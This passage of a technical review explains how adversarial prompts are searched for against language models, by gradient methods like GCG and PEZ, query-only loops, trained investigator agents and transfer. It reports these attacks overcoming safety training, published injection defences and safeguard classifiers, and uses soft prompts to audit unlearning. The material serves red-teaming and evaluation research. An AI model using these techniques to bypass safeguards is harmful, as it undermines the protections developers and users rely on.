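Considering all positions makes a surprisingly large difference. Zou and colleagues gave AutoPrompt and GCG the same number of evaluations per step and used each to try to make a model output each of 100 exact strings that its safety training discouraged. On Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, AutoPrompt succeeded with 25% of the strings and GCG with 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 3% and 57%. AutoPrompt chooses a position before testing whether any good swap exists there, which probably wastes many of its steps.

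The same procedure can search for a universal prompt, one that works across many inputs. To make a model answer "green tea" after many breakfast sentences, a tester would add up the gradients and the losses over all the sentences. Zou and colleagues got better results by starting with one input and adding the next only when the prompt worked on those before it.

### Why the estimate is often wrong

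A straight-line estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is seldom a small change. Suppose each embedding were a single number u and the loss were (u − 1)². The current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a token at 0.5, the estimated change of −1 is reasonably close to the true change of −0.75. For a token at 3, the estimated change is −6, but the loss rises by 3. The estimated change grows in proportion to the distance, so ranking tokens by it can favour distant ones, for which it is least reliable.

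Soft prompt training has less trouble with this because its steps are small. AutoPrompt and GCG make up for the poor estimates by testing many candidates. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which looks for tokens that make models malfunction, instead restricts its search to tokens near the current one.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how much the estimate helps. They wanted to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to learn what the feature represents. They returned to prompts from earlier GCG runs on 50 features and tried new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. Within that shortlist, a high rank hardly made a swap more likely to improve the prompt, although the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, the swaps that improved the prompt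 tended to have better estimates. The gradient is therefore much better for narrowing the vocabulary than for picking the best swap. A gradient shortlist also leaves out many good swaps, including some useful punctuation and formatting tokens that had among the worst estimates.

The outcome of a GCG run also depends on chance. Cardoso and colleagues repeated the search from identical starting prompts and found that the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation known from ordinary text. In 62% of comparisons, starting from model-written text worked better than starting from random tokens. A tester who runs GCG only once may easily miss a prompt that a second run would find.

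BEAST, which builds a prompt token by token without gradients, beat GCG on 44% of 486 features, and a hybrid of the two beat GCG on 70%. The exact percentages may not carry over to a safety test, because they come from one small model and activating a feature is a different objective from forcing a target. Gradient-free searches over text often beat gradient searches on other tasks too, as the next section explains.

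### Letting small updates add up

Wen and colleagues found a way to use small gradient steps and still end with text. Their method, called PEZ, keeps a soft prompt P in the background and repeats three operations:

1. Round P to the nearest tokens, which gives a hard prompt P′.
2. Run the model on P′ and compute the gradient of the loss there.
3. Apply that gradient to P, not to P′: P ← P − η ∇L(P′).

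At the end, PEZ rounds P once more and returns the text. PEZ computes every loss and gradient on a prompt that someone could type, rather than on vectors that lie between tokens.

The background vectors matter because a single update is usually too small to reach another token. Suppose two tokens are at 0 and 1 on a line, and each update moves 0.1 to the right. A method that rounds after every update and continues from the rounded point goes from 0 to 0.1, returns to 0, and never gets further. PEZ instead adds each update to the unrounded background vector, which reaches 0.6 after six updates and rounds to the second token. Wen and colleagues took the idea from work on training neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, where researchers had met the same problem.

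PEZ needs only one forward and one backward pass per update, so it uses much less computation than GCG. In one harmless application, Wen and colleagues searched for eight-token prompts that would make an image generator reproduce a given picture's content. On one set of pictures, the generated images scored 0.697 for similarity to the originals. A specialised tool that used about 77 tokens, an image-captioning model and a large bank of phrases scored 0.707.

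They also compared hard and soft prompts on film reviews. GPT-2 Large classified 80.8% of the reviews correctly with a bare template, 88.1% with a PEZ prompt and 93.4% with a soft prompt. The soft prompt worked only on the model they had trained it for, while the hard prompts also helped other models. For example, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 72.4% on OPT-6.7B, a larger model from a different developer.

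PEZ did far worse when Zou and colleagues used it to force exact strings, failing on all 100 strings for both models. They ran 16 PEZ searches at once for 500 steps, by a rough count a tenth of the computation that GCG used, so we can't tell from this comparison how well PEZ would do with the same amount. The task may also explain some of the difference, because very few prompts may produce one exact string, while many can improve a classifier or describe a picture.

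### What theory says about hard prompts

All of these methods can fail to find a suitable prompt even when one exists, and probably no efficient method can avoid this in every case. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that the following problem is NP-complete: given a transformer, a list of questions with the desired answers, and a loss threshold, decide whether any hard prompt reaches the threshold. The prompt's length may be at most a polynomial in the length of the answers (for example, their length squared). Solutions to an NP-complete problem are quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

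The proof starts from 3-SAT, the logic puzzle of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. For any such puzzle, Yu and colleagues construct a transformer and a task so that a suitable prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always quickly determine whether such a prompt exists would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. The result holds even for a single question and answer.

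This is a worst-case result about transformers with specially constructed weights, and it leaves open how hard the search is on models trained on ordinary text. GCG made Vicuna output 88% of the target strings exactly in 500 steps, so many practical cases are not that hard. But the theorem implies that no fast search can be guaranteed to find a prompt whenever one exists, unless NP-complete problems turn out to be easy. A model whose developer wanted to hide something might also be closer to the worst case than an ordinary model.

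Yu and colleagues also compared what hard and soft prompts can achieve in principle. Earlier researchers had proved that soft prompts can make suitable transformers memorise any finite dataset. Hard prompts of polynomial length cannot do this, because for some lists of questions they cannot steer any transformer to every possible list of answers. The proof uses two questions for which any transformer's outputs grow more alike as the prompt gets longer, so the transformer cannot give each question its own answer.

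Yu and colleagues caution that the earlier proofs about soft prompts used quite different settings. The negative result also depends on answers of unlimited length. If the answers have a maximum length, one can design a transformer for which hard prompts suffice, at least when no question is the beginning of another. So the theorem gives no reason to expect hard prompts to fail on a benchmark with short answers.

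**Prompts that are too short** fail partly because there are too few of them. If a model always picks its most probable token, ten-token prompts from a vocabulary of 32,000 can produce at most 32,000¹⁰ different replies to a question, but there are 32,000²⁰ possible 20-token answers. A short prompt also has less influence over a long answer. Yu and colleagues proved that for any given transformer, once the answer is long enough, a much shorter prompt hardly changes the average loss per token.

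When a prompt is far longer than the answer, the model gives an answer nearly the same probability for any two questions that have the same length and end in the same token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues proved this only for particular transformers.

The theorems guarantee that these effects appear at some length, but that length depends on the model and could be beyond anything a tester would use. A small experiment by Yu and colleagues gives some idea of what happens in practice. They gave four models 90 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, with different prompts. For Qwen-14B and GPT-OSS-120B, the number of problems solved at the first attempt was:

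| Prompt | Qwen-14B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 59 |
| A short request for a step-by-step proof | 19 | 59 |
| A hint drawn from the problem's own solution | 72 | 84 |
| The hints for all 90 problems together | 61 | 77 |

The short prompt made no difference. The hints helped, but they contained the main idea of each solution, so their success does not show that longer prompts are better. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because both prompts contain the right hint. The 89 extra hints did some harm, but the models still solved more problems than with no prompt, so they could still follow the questions despite the long prompt.

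Yu and colleagues also worked out how many examples guarantee that a prompt will work on new inputs. The number grows in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, their formula requires about 176,000 examples for 95% confidence that the success rate in the search is within ten percentage points of the true rate. It requires this many because the guarantee covers every prompt the search might have chosen. If a tester fixes the prompt first and then tries it on fresh inputs, a standard statistical bound gives the same assurance with about 185 examples. In practice, prompts can also generalise from far fewer examples than the theory requires. Zou and colleagues searched for a universal prompt for Llama-2-7B-Chat with 25 requests, and it succeeded on 88% of those and 84% of 100 new ones.

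### Weak optimisers and failed searches

Better search methods have repeatedly found prompts that earlier ones missed. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents 33 earlier methods with their results, and the agents developed stronger ones. Like GCG, all the new methods need gradients from the model under attack.

One test used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best earlier method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 new requests, and the agents' best method on 80%. The other test used Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model hardened against instructions hidden in untrusted text. The target was a single harmless word. The best earlier method, with its settings tuned automatically, succeeded in 82% of 50 cases, and the agents' best methods succeeded in all of them. The agents had developed these methods on other, smaller models, with random strings as targets.

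Most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing methods, and *Claudini* reports no fundamentally new algorithm. The earlier methods therefore had much room for improvement, and 80% is unlikely to be the limit either.

The safeguard test also shows why the loss during a search is a poor way to compare methods. The strongest earlier method reached a loss of 0.02 on the request it trained on but 0.91 on new requests. The agents' best method had a higher training loss, 0.13, but a loss of only 0.23 on new requests.

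Many earlier searches that found no working prompt therefore failed partly because the optimiser was weak. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt produced only 3 of the 100 strings, while GCG produced 57. Carlini and colleagues had already suspected this problem in 2023, when a brute-force test showed that the attacks of the time missed prompts known to exist.

As with soft prompts, a failed search is more informative if the same set-up succeeds on targets that some prompt is known to produce. In *Claudini*, the targets are random ten-token strings and the prompts are 15 tokens long. A prompt should be able to produce such a target by asking the model to repeat the string, and a tester can confirm this by typing the request.

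## How to search for a text prompt with queries alone

A tester who can only send queries can test candidate prompts as GCG does, but has no gradient to shortlist them and so needs another source of candidates.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe both automated and human attacks on language models as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them, selects the most promising, and updates the method for producing the next ones. The loop works for harmless targets too. Suppose a tester wants a model behind a text interface to continue "At breakfast I like to drink" with "green tea".

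1. **Propose.** Write ten sentences to put in front, such as "I gave up coffee years ago".
2. **Score.** Send each one with the breakfast sentence 20 times, and count the replies that begin with "green tea".
3. **Select.** Keep the three sentences with the highest counts.
4. **Update.** Write new variants of those three, perhaps adding a Japanese teapot to the best one, and go back to step 2.

Each round takes 200 queries. The tester can also leave the proposing to a program. GrIPS makes simple edits to the phrases of an instruction. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of prompts and makes new ones by changing words in one prompt or joining parts of two. (Auditors also run large evolutionary searches for odd behaviour that they can't name in advance, which a later section covers.)

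Most random edits make a sentence worse, so newer searches often have a language model write the variants. In the search by Nasr and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a description of the goal and a sample of earlier attempts with their scores, then wrote eight new candidates. The program sorted prompts into a grid by length and diversity and kept only the best one in each cell, which stopped a single successful style from displacing the others. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler genetic algorithm and doubt that the choice of algorithm makes much difference.

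With reinforcement learning, the update step changes the weights of the model that proposes prompts. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a small version of GPT-2 as the proposer and trained only a small network inserted into it. The proposer chose a prompt's tokens one by one and got a reward when the prompt was complete. Training made well-rewarded choices more likely. This requires backpropagation only through the proposer, which the tester owns.

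Deng and colleagues' five-token prompts gave RoBERTa-large an average accuracy of 75.8% on seven sets of reviews and news articles, with 16 training examples per category. Soft prompts trained by backpropagation averaged 69.2%, and the gradient-based AutoPrompt averaged 56.7%. The small training sets probably account for some of AutoPrompt's low score, since Shin and colleagues had used thousands of reviews with it. The best prompts were often gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either" for rewriting negative reviews as positive ones. When Deng and colleagues restricted the search to fluent text, the rewritten reviews kept much less of the original meaning.

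### What each kind of feedback is worth

Feedback is least informative when it shows only whether the model did what the tester wanted. If "green tea" has a probability of 1%, a prompt has an 82% chance of scoring zero in 20 tries, so the search may have no way to rank prompts in the first rounds. The tester would need about 2,300 replies to each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that another prompt doubles the probability to 2%. An interface that returned token probabilities would show the difference with one query per prompt, as a fall in the loss from 4.6 to 3.9. Nasr and colleagues say that the search becomes essentially random when the only feedback is success or failure.

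A judge's score gives the search something to improve before any prompt succeeds. The judge is usually another language model, which reads the reply and rates how close it came to the goal. In the search by Nasr and colleagues, the judge scored replies from 1 to 10, and the model that wrote the variants received the scores and the replies. This method needs only text from the model under test. Deng and colleagues also used only text output when they searched for prompts that made GPT-2 XL rewrite negative reviews as positive ones. Other models scored each rewritten review for sentiment and for how well it kept the meaning. On a combined measure that also included fluency, their prompts scored 61.4 and handwritten ones 53.4.

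Token probabilities are more precise than a judge's scores, and they respond to small changes in the prompt. When Sun and colleagues compared ways of scoring soft prompts, searches guided by the loss did much better than searches guided by accuracy. Small changes to a prompt nearly always change the loss, but most leave accuracy the same because it can take only 33 values with 32 training examples.

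Probabilities help less when the goal isn't to produce a particular string. Nasr and colleagues found that log-probabilities didn't help in their search against AI agents, where the goal was an action such as sending an email. An agent can take the same action through many different wordings, which may be why the probability of any one wording was a poor guide.

A fine-tuning service may also report the training loss. If a tester uploads a prompt with "green tea" as the desired reply, the loss at the start of training is roughly the token-forcing loss, so the tester can estimate it even if the ordinary interface returns no probabilities. But each measurement requires a training job, the service may round the loss or average it over many examples, and later losses are for a model that training has already changed.

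A search can raise its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. In one test by Nasr and colleagues, the attacking model learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The score rose, but it no longer measured how good the defence was. Deng and colleagues expected a similar problem with classification, where a prompt can earn a high reward by making one category likely for every input, so they gave much larger rewards for correct answers. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, which seems necessary for any result used to support a safety claim.

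### Soft prompts without backpropagation

Losing the gradient hurts a soft prompt search more than a text search, because a soft prompt search uses the gradient to set the direction of every step. A text search uses it to shortlist candidate tokens, and a language model can write a new shortlist instead.

The obvious replacement is to nudge one number at a time by a small amount h, a method called finite differences:

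∂L/∂Pᵢ ≈ [L(P + h eᵢ) − L(P)] / h

Here eᵢ is a vector with a one in place i and zeros elsewhere. According to the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), computing a full gradient this way takes one run at the starting point and one more for each number. The ten-vector soft prompt in the alphabetical-order example has 40,960 numbers, so its gradient takes 40,961 forward runs.

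Backpropagation's forward and backward passes together typically require only two to three times as much computation as running the function once, however many numbers the function takes as input, according to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). The 256,000 forward runs of a standard GCG search are enough for only six finite-difference gradients, while training a soft prompt can take thousands of updates. Finite-difference estimates are also inexact, because reducing h lowers the approximation error but raises the rounding error, as explained in *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation.

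Practical methods therefore don't try to estimate every derivative. In Black-Box Tuning, Sun and colleagues used soft prompts of 50 vectors with 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 in all, but searched over only 500 numbers:

P = P₀ + A z

P₀ holds the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens, A is a fixed random matrix with 51,200 rows and 500 columns, and z is the list of 500 numbers. Changing one number in z moves all 50 vectors a little, each in a direction set by A.

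The search for a good z used an evolutionary method called CMA-ES, which keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over possible values of z. In each round, it draws 20 candidates and gets the loss for each. It then shifts the distribution towards the best ones and reshapes it to favour directions that have lowered the loss. The budget of 8,000 calls allows 400 rounds, and each call can cover the whole training set.

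On seven classification tasks with 16 training examples per category, Black-Box Tuning gave RoBERTa-large an average score of 73.0. Handwritten prompts scored 62.6, soft prompts trained by backpropagation 63.5, and full fine-tuning 78.9. Sun and colleagues suspect that the soft prompts trained by backpropagation overfitted the few examples, which would explain why they scored lower than prompts found with less information. This fits their finding that backpropagation lowered the training loss faster. The result therefore concerns generalisation from little data and doesn't show that a search without gradients is better at reaching a given target.

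Later work found that searching only 500 numbers was a limitation. Cai, Huang and He (2026), in *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search*, estimated that the useful directions for improving a prompt on such tasks span at most about 250 dimensions, however long the prompt is. A random matrix may miss these directions, even though there seem to be few enough to justify searching a small space. On all seven tasks tested, with a five-vector prompt and 10,000 evaluations, searching all 5,120 numbers gave a lower training loss than searching 500 (0.007 compared with 0.031 in one case).

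Cai and colleagues then dropped the matrix and searched the full space with simpler methods. One adds random noise to the current prompt, keeps the result if the loss falls, and adjusts the size of the noise based on how often this works. Another, which uses a population of prompts, roughly matched Black-Box Tuning's training loss on most tasks within 5,000 evaluations, far fewer than a single finite-difference gradient would take. It did worse on new examples until they added a loss term that discouraged overfitting. All these experiments used classification tasks and older models, and forcing a long exact answer from a current model could be much harder.

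In *Reliable Gradient-free and Likelihood-free Prompt Tuning*, Shen, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) assumed an interface that accepts vectors but returns only the predicted label, without the logits that Black-Box Tuning needs. CMA-ES often got stuck with so little feedback. The researchers instead drew many lists of 500 numbers and kept those whose prompts classified enough training examples correctly. In each round, they perturbed the lists they had kept and raised the required number of correct examples by one.

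This method averaged 70.1. With access to logits, Black-Box Tuning averaged 72.9 in the paper's own rerun, and a combination of several searches averaged 74.4. Nearly all of the gap to Black-Box Tuning came from one dataset with 14 categories, where this method scored 57.4 and Black-Box Tuning scored 76.9. On the other six datasets, which had two to four categories, they averaged 72.2 and 72.3. With so few possible answers, labels alone worked about as well as probabilities. A safety test usually looks for one reply among a vast number, so losing the probabilities should hurt it much more.

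In practice, a tester who can send vectors usually has the weights as well, and then backpropagation is the natural choice.

### Training a model to do the searching

The searches described so far all start over for each new target. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) used three stages of training to produce an investigator model that reads a target and writes a prompt for it. In most of their experiments, the investigator and the model under test both started as Llama 3.1 8B, an open model.

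1. Collect many ordinary prompts and record the replies of the model under test. Then train the investigator in reverse, to predict the prompt from the reply. Replies are easy to collect, and one experiment used a million of them.
2. Give the investigator new targets and have it write several prompts x for each target y. Compare the probabilities p(y | x) and train the investigator to favour the better prompts, using a method called direct preference optimisation.
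3. Repeat stage 2 with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written. The reward becomes r = log p(y | x) − λ log q(x | y), where q(x | y) is the probability that the earlier versions would write x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty is there because, after stage 2 alone, the investigator often relied on a single strategy, asking the model to repeat the target. This produces the string but reveals little about the model. With the penalty, later versions found other approaches, such as writing a heading or the start of a passage that the target would continue. Variety also improved the results. On 4,096 test passages, the average log-probability of the target under the best of several prompts was −0.84 after stage 1, −0.62 after stage 2 and −0.53 after stage 3.

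The target can also be a description instead of an exact string. Li and colleagues used 3,600 descriptions of replies that support a common misconception, such as that red capes make bulls angry. The investigator got a supporting reply for 85% of the misconceptions with 25 prompts each, and for 93% with 75 prompts each. These rates may be too high, because the judge was another copy of the 8-billion-weight model under test and some of the successes are doubtful. In one, the prompt was a first-person account by someone bitten by a vampire. The model played along with the story, which counted as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires.

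Training an investigator requires the token probabilities of the model under test, so the method is grey-box. Once trained, the investigator needs only text access, and it can write prompts for a new target without another search.

### Trying prompts found on another model

A tester can also find a prompt on an open model and send it to a closed one, a step called transfer. Transfer plausibly works sometimes, because developers train their models on similar text.

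Deng and colleagues found that prompts transferred better from small models to large ones than the reverse. Two-token prompts found on RoBERTa-base classified 88.2% of film reviews correctly on that model and 89.9% on RoBERTa-large. Prompts found on RoBERTa-large were 90.7% accurate on that model but only 76.8% accurate on the smallest model of the family. A tester might therefore save money by searching on a small model first.

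Li and colleagues sent prompts written for Llama 3.1 8B to larger and closed models. The tests used exact strings that safety training discourages and 50 requests that models should refuse, with up to 25 prompts for each:

| Model that received the prompts | Exact strings | Requests | Requests, synthetic chats in stage 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
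| GPT-4o (as a system message) | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (as a user message) | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

Transfer was strong within the Llama family but much weaker to the closed models, which date from 2024. For the main results, the first stage of training used real conversations between people and chatbots, which may include attacks that people had already invented. When Li and colleagues replaced these with synthetic conversations (last column), most of the success on closed models disappeared. Much of the transfer to closed models may therefore have come from attacks that people had invented and that were in the training data, and the search on Llama may have added little.

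Transferred prompts that only partly work are also useful, because they are better starting points than random text for a query search on the closed model.

### Why more access need not give a better text prompt

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against harmful requests and against malicious instructions hidden in documents. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and the success rate was above 90% for most of them. They used gradients against only one defence, RPO, which adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent harmful answers. The gradient attack, an implementation of GCG, succeeded in 96% of cases, and the attack trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 98%.

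Gradients gave no visible advantage here, though a two-point difference on a single defence can't show which method is better. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

A tester with the weights can also run every query-only search, so with unlimited time the extra access could never lead to a worse prompt. With a limited budget it can, because time spent on a gradient search may be wasted. The search's estimates of what a token swap will do are often wrong. GCG also changes one token at a time, so to get from a command to a story it would have to pass through many prompts that are worse than either, whereas a language model can propose the story in one step. A gradient search also needs a differentiable loss, normally the probability of a string chosen in advance, while a query search can score the goal itself,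 such as whether an agent sent the email.

Information about the defence can matter as much as access to the model. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs an agent a second time with a different request and compares the actions it takes in the two runs. The query search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and in 95% when the attacker had a full description of it.

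In a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, at least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. However, this compares a single run of the search with the best of many people. Only one of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios beat the search, with 75%. Results varied a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to help. A single run usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so a tester with queries left is probably better off starting a new run than continuing.

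Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that automated search with queries alone had succeeded against deployed safeguard classifiers.

The case against gradients is weaker than when Nasr and colleagues gave their advice in October 2025. The best gradient methods in *Claudini*, which came later, never failed against Meta-SecAlign-70B. Nasr and colleagues had reached a 96% success rate on the same model with queries alone, though in a different kind of test. A tester who has the weights should run both kinds of search. The weights also help the query search, since they provide exact probabilities and leave compute as the only limit on the number of queries.

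## How to tell whether a soft prompt revealed knowledge or supplied it

Answer forcing means making a model emit a target that the search itself supplied, whether or not the model had already learned it. A text prompt can do this with an instruction to repeat a string, as the prompts from Li and colleagues' investigator often did, and anyone who reads the prompt can see that it contains the answer. A soft prompt can also supply the answer, but nobody can read it in the vectors.

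Researchers have argued about answer forcing mostly in connection with unlearning, the attempt to remove information such as private data, copyrighted text or dangerous knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Ordinary test questions can't show whether the model has lost the information or only stopped giving it, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes this problem as still unsolved. Recovering an answer with a soft prompt search suggests that the model still has the information, but only if the soft prompt didn't supply the answer.

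### Questioning a model trained to forget

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used soft prompts to query two kinds of unlearned model. The first was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The second was a group of Llama 2 models that Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned on TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about fictitious authors, and then trained to forget 1% of that dataset.

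They placed the trained vectors after the question and updated them like this:

e ← e − α · sign(∇ₑ L(F(x ‖ e), y))

Here x is the embedded question, e is the soft prompt, ‖ joins the two, F is the model, y is the target and L is the token-forcing loss. The sign function replaces each derivative with +1 or −1, so each update changes every number in e by the same amount, α = 0.001. The vectors in e started as the embeddings of exclamation marks and were updated 100 times.

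The target did not contain the answer. For TOFU it was always "Sure, the answer is". For Harry Potter, GPT-4 wrote an opening for each question, and the researchers checked by hand that none leaked the answer. The search therefore only pushed the model to begin answering, and the model had to finish the sentence.

Schwinn and colleagues reasoned that deleted information shouldn't come out on any attempt, so they used a cumulative success rate:

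CU = (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ

where n is the number of questions and δᵢ is 1 if the correct answer to question i appears in at least one reply, and 0 otherwise. In the preprint, they collected a reply after every update. In one variant they also decoded text from each of the model's 32 layers, which gives up to 3,200 texts per question. The conference version by Schwinn and colleagues used only 20 attempts.

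These are the preprint's results on 55 Harry Potter questions, with the best soft prompt of each kind:

| Model and method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original Llama 2, ordinary prompt | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, ordinary prompt | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompt, last layer only | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, soft prompt, all layers | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples, no soft prompt | 27.8% |
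| Unlearned model, soft prompt and sampling combined | 38.2% |

The unlearned model seems to recover nearly everything with the soft prompt in large part because it had many tries at each question, while the original model had one. Random sampling with no soft prompt did almost as well. The soft prompt did make each reply more likely to be correct. About 9.7% of replies were correct when it had triggered the intended opening, compared with 3.6% of the random samples.

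One soft prompt shared by all the questions worked better than a separate one for each, and using 20 vectors worked worse than using one. Schwinn and colleagues attribute both results to overfitting. They also trained a single vector on a quarter of the questions, and with it the model answered 28.6% of the rest correctly.

The TOFU evaluation used ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a reply shares with the reference answer. Ordinary prompts scored 0.26 to 0.28, and soft prompts scored 0.49 to 0.54. Soft prompts still scored as high as 0.52 on held-out questions.

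### The same kind of search on a model that never knew

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) compared the original model, which had never seen the TOFU material, with a version fine-tuned on TOFU and with fine-tuned versions that had then gone through one of seven unlearning methods. If a soft prompt search can audit unlearning, it should find the TOFU answers easily in the fine-tuned model and with more difficulty in the original.

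Chen and colleagues trained a soft prompt for each question for up to 3,000 updates. If it failed, they doubled the number of vectors and tried again, up to 16. The average number of vectors needed was:

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, not trained on TOFU | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Unlearned, seven methods | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The standard deviations were all above 3, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. But when Chen and colleagues allowed 10,000 updates, one or two vectors were enough for every answer, so almost no difference was possible.

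They then used random strings, which no model could have learned. Each string was drawn from the 94 visible characters on a standard keyboard. One vector was enough to make a model produce 150 random characters, and ten were enough for over 400. (The paper's introduction has "tokens" in one place, but the experiment counted characters.) Some runs failed, so they restarted them with different random seeds, up to ten times per string.

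### How far the criticism reaches

Chen and colleagues trained their soft prompts to produce the answer itself, while Schwinn and colleagues trained theirs to produce an opening that left the answer out. The finding that a soft prompt can force any answer therefore refutes an audit that supplies the answer and measures how hard it is to force, but not the audit Schwinn and colleagues ran, because their search had no access to the answers.

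In their preprint, Chen and colleagues call soft prompt attacks "an inadequate tool for auditing unlearning". In the published abstract, they write more cautiously that the attacks "can be" inadequate "in a strong auditor setting" and must be used carefully. The more cautious version fits the evidence better. An auditor who already has the answer is in an unusual position, and an attacker who already had it would gain little by making the model repeat it. But Chen and colleagues warn that a partial answer might be enough to get the rest, which would be a real danger.

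One remaining doubt about the results of Schwinn and colleagues is that the model may have guessed some answers by luck. If a model has a 1% chance of guessing an answer in each reply, it has an 18% chance of guessing it at least once in 20 replies and a 63% chance in 100. But luck is a poor explanation for some of the unlearned model's Harry Potter answers, such as the village of Hogsmeade and the giant spider Aragog. Even if a model that had never encountered the books had a one-in-a-million chance of producing "Aragog" in each reply, it would have only a 0.3% chance of producing it at least once in 3,200 replies. The Harry Potter experiment is therefore good evidence that some knowledge survived. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) supports this, since other methods also extracted more knowledge from the same model than a baseline would explain.

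The TOFU result is harder to interpret. ROUGE-1 gives credit for any word shared with the reference answer, so a fluent reply that repeats the question can score well even if its facts are wrong. Pushing the model to begin with "Sure, the answer is" might improve only the fluency. Schwinn and colleagues note that they did not check whether the attack made the model invent more answers, and their preprint does not report testing the attack on a Llama 2 that had never seen TOFU. Chen and colleagues tested such a model, but with a target that contained the answer. Running the answer-free target on the original, fine-tuned and unlearned models would take little work and would show whether the attack recovers TOFU facts or only raises the score.

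### How much information a prompt can carry

Soft prompts are so good at answer forcing because there are so many possible ones. Forcing every string in a collection takes at least as many prompts as there are strings, as it does with the short prompts that Yu and colleagues studied.

There are 94¹⁵⁰ strings of 150 characters. In bits, that is

150 × log₂ 94 ≈ 983

A hard token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most log₂ 32,000 ≈ 14.97 bits. Specifying one such string takes 983 bits, so a tester needs at least 66 hard tokens (983 / 14.97 ≈ 65.7) to be able to force every such string. Prompts of 20 hard tokens could force at most about one string in 10²⁰⁶. For strings of 400 characters, the minimum is 176 tokens.

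The same limit hardly restricts a soft prompt. One vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds 65,536 bits, enough in principle for about 10,000 random characters. The model can't use all of that capacity, but producing the 150 characters requires less than 2% of it.

Counting bits suggests that using hard prompts prevents answer forcing only when the answer is long. Chen and colleagues suggest that hard prompts may suit audits better because they are weaker, though they leave this to future work. But a prompt has to supply only the bits of the answer that the model can't already predict, which is −log₂ p for an answer of probability p. In the breakfast example, "green tea" had a probability of 1%, so it takes only 6.6 bits, which fit in a single hard token. Many test answers are names or dates and would fit into a few tokens.

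For longer passages, a tester can compare the length of the prompt with the length of the output. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, recommend a measure called the adversarial compression ratio:

ACR(M, y) = |y| / |x*|

The ratio |y|/|x*| divides the length of a text y, in tokens, by the length of x*, the shortest hard prompt that makes the model produce y exactly. If a prompt of 10 tokens produces a passage of 50, the ratio is 5, and the model must have contributed much of the passage. A high ratio is strong evidence that the model has memorised the passage, unless the passage is so predictable that any fluent model could complete it. A low ratio is only weak evidence against memorisation, because the search may have missed a shorter prompt.

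### Room for the answers is not the same as having them

Feng and colleagues also used a bit count to question an earlier audit. In that audit, Łucki and colleagues had searched for a 100-token hard prompt that would restore an unlearned model's performance on a multiple-choice biology test. With the prompt, the model got nearly 55% of some 1,300 questions right. Each question had four options, so Feng and colleagues estimate that storing the correct answers would take about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The prompt could hold about 1,500, so it had room for them. (Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right anyway, so about 1,040 bits would be enough.)

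The count doesn't show where the answers came from. Łucki and colleagues used fewer than ten questions in the search, and nine four-option answers contain only 18 bits of information, so the prompt can't have learned the other answers from those examples. But information could have entered another way, because the search also steered the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original model, which still had the knowledge. Using the original model as a guide therefore weakens an auditor's claim that the answers came from the unlearned one.

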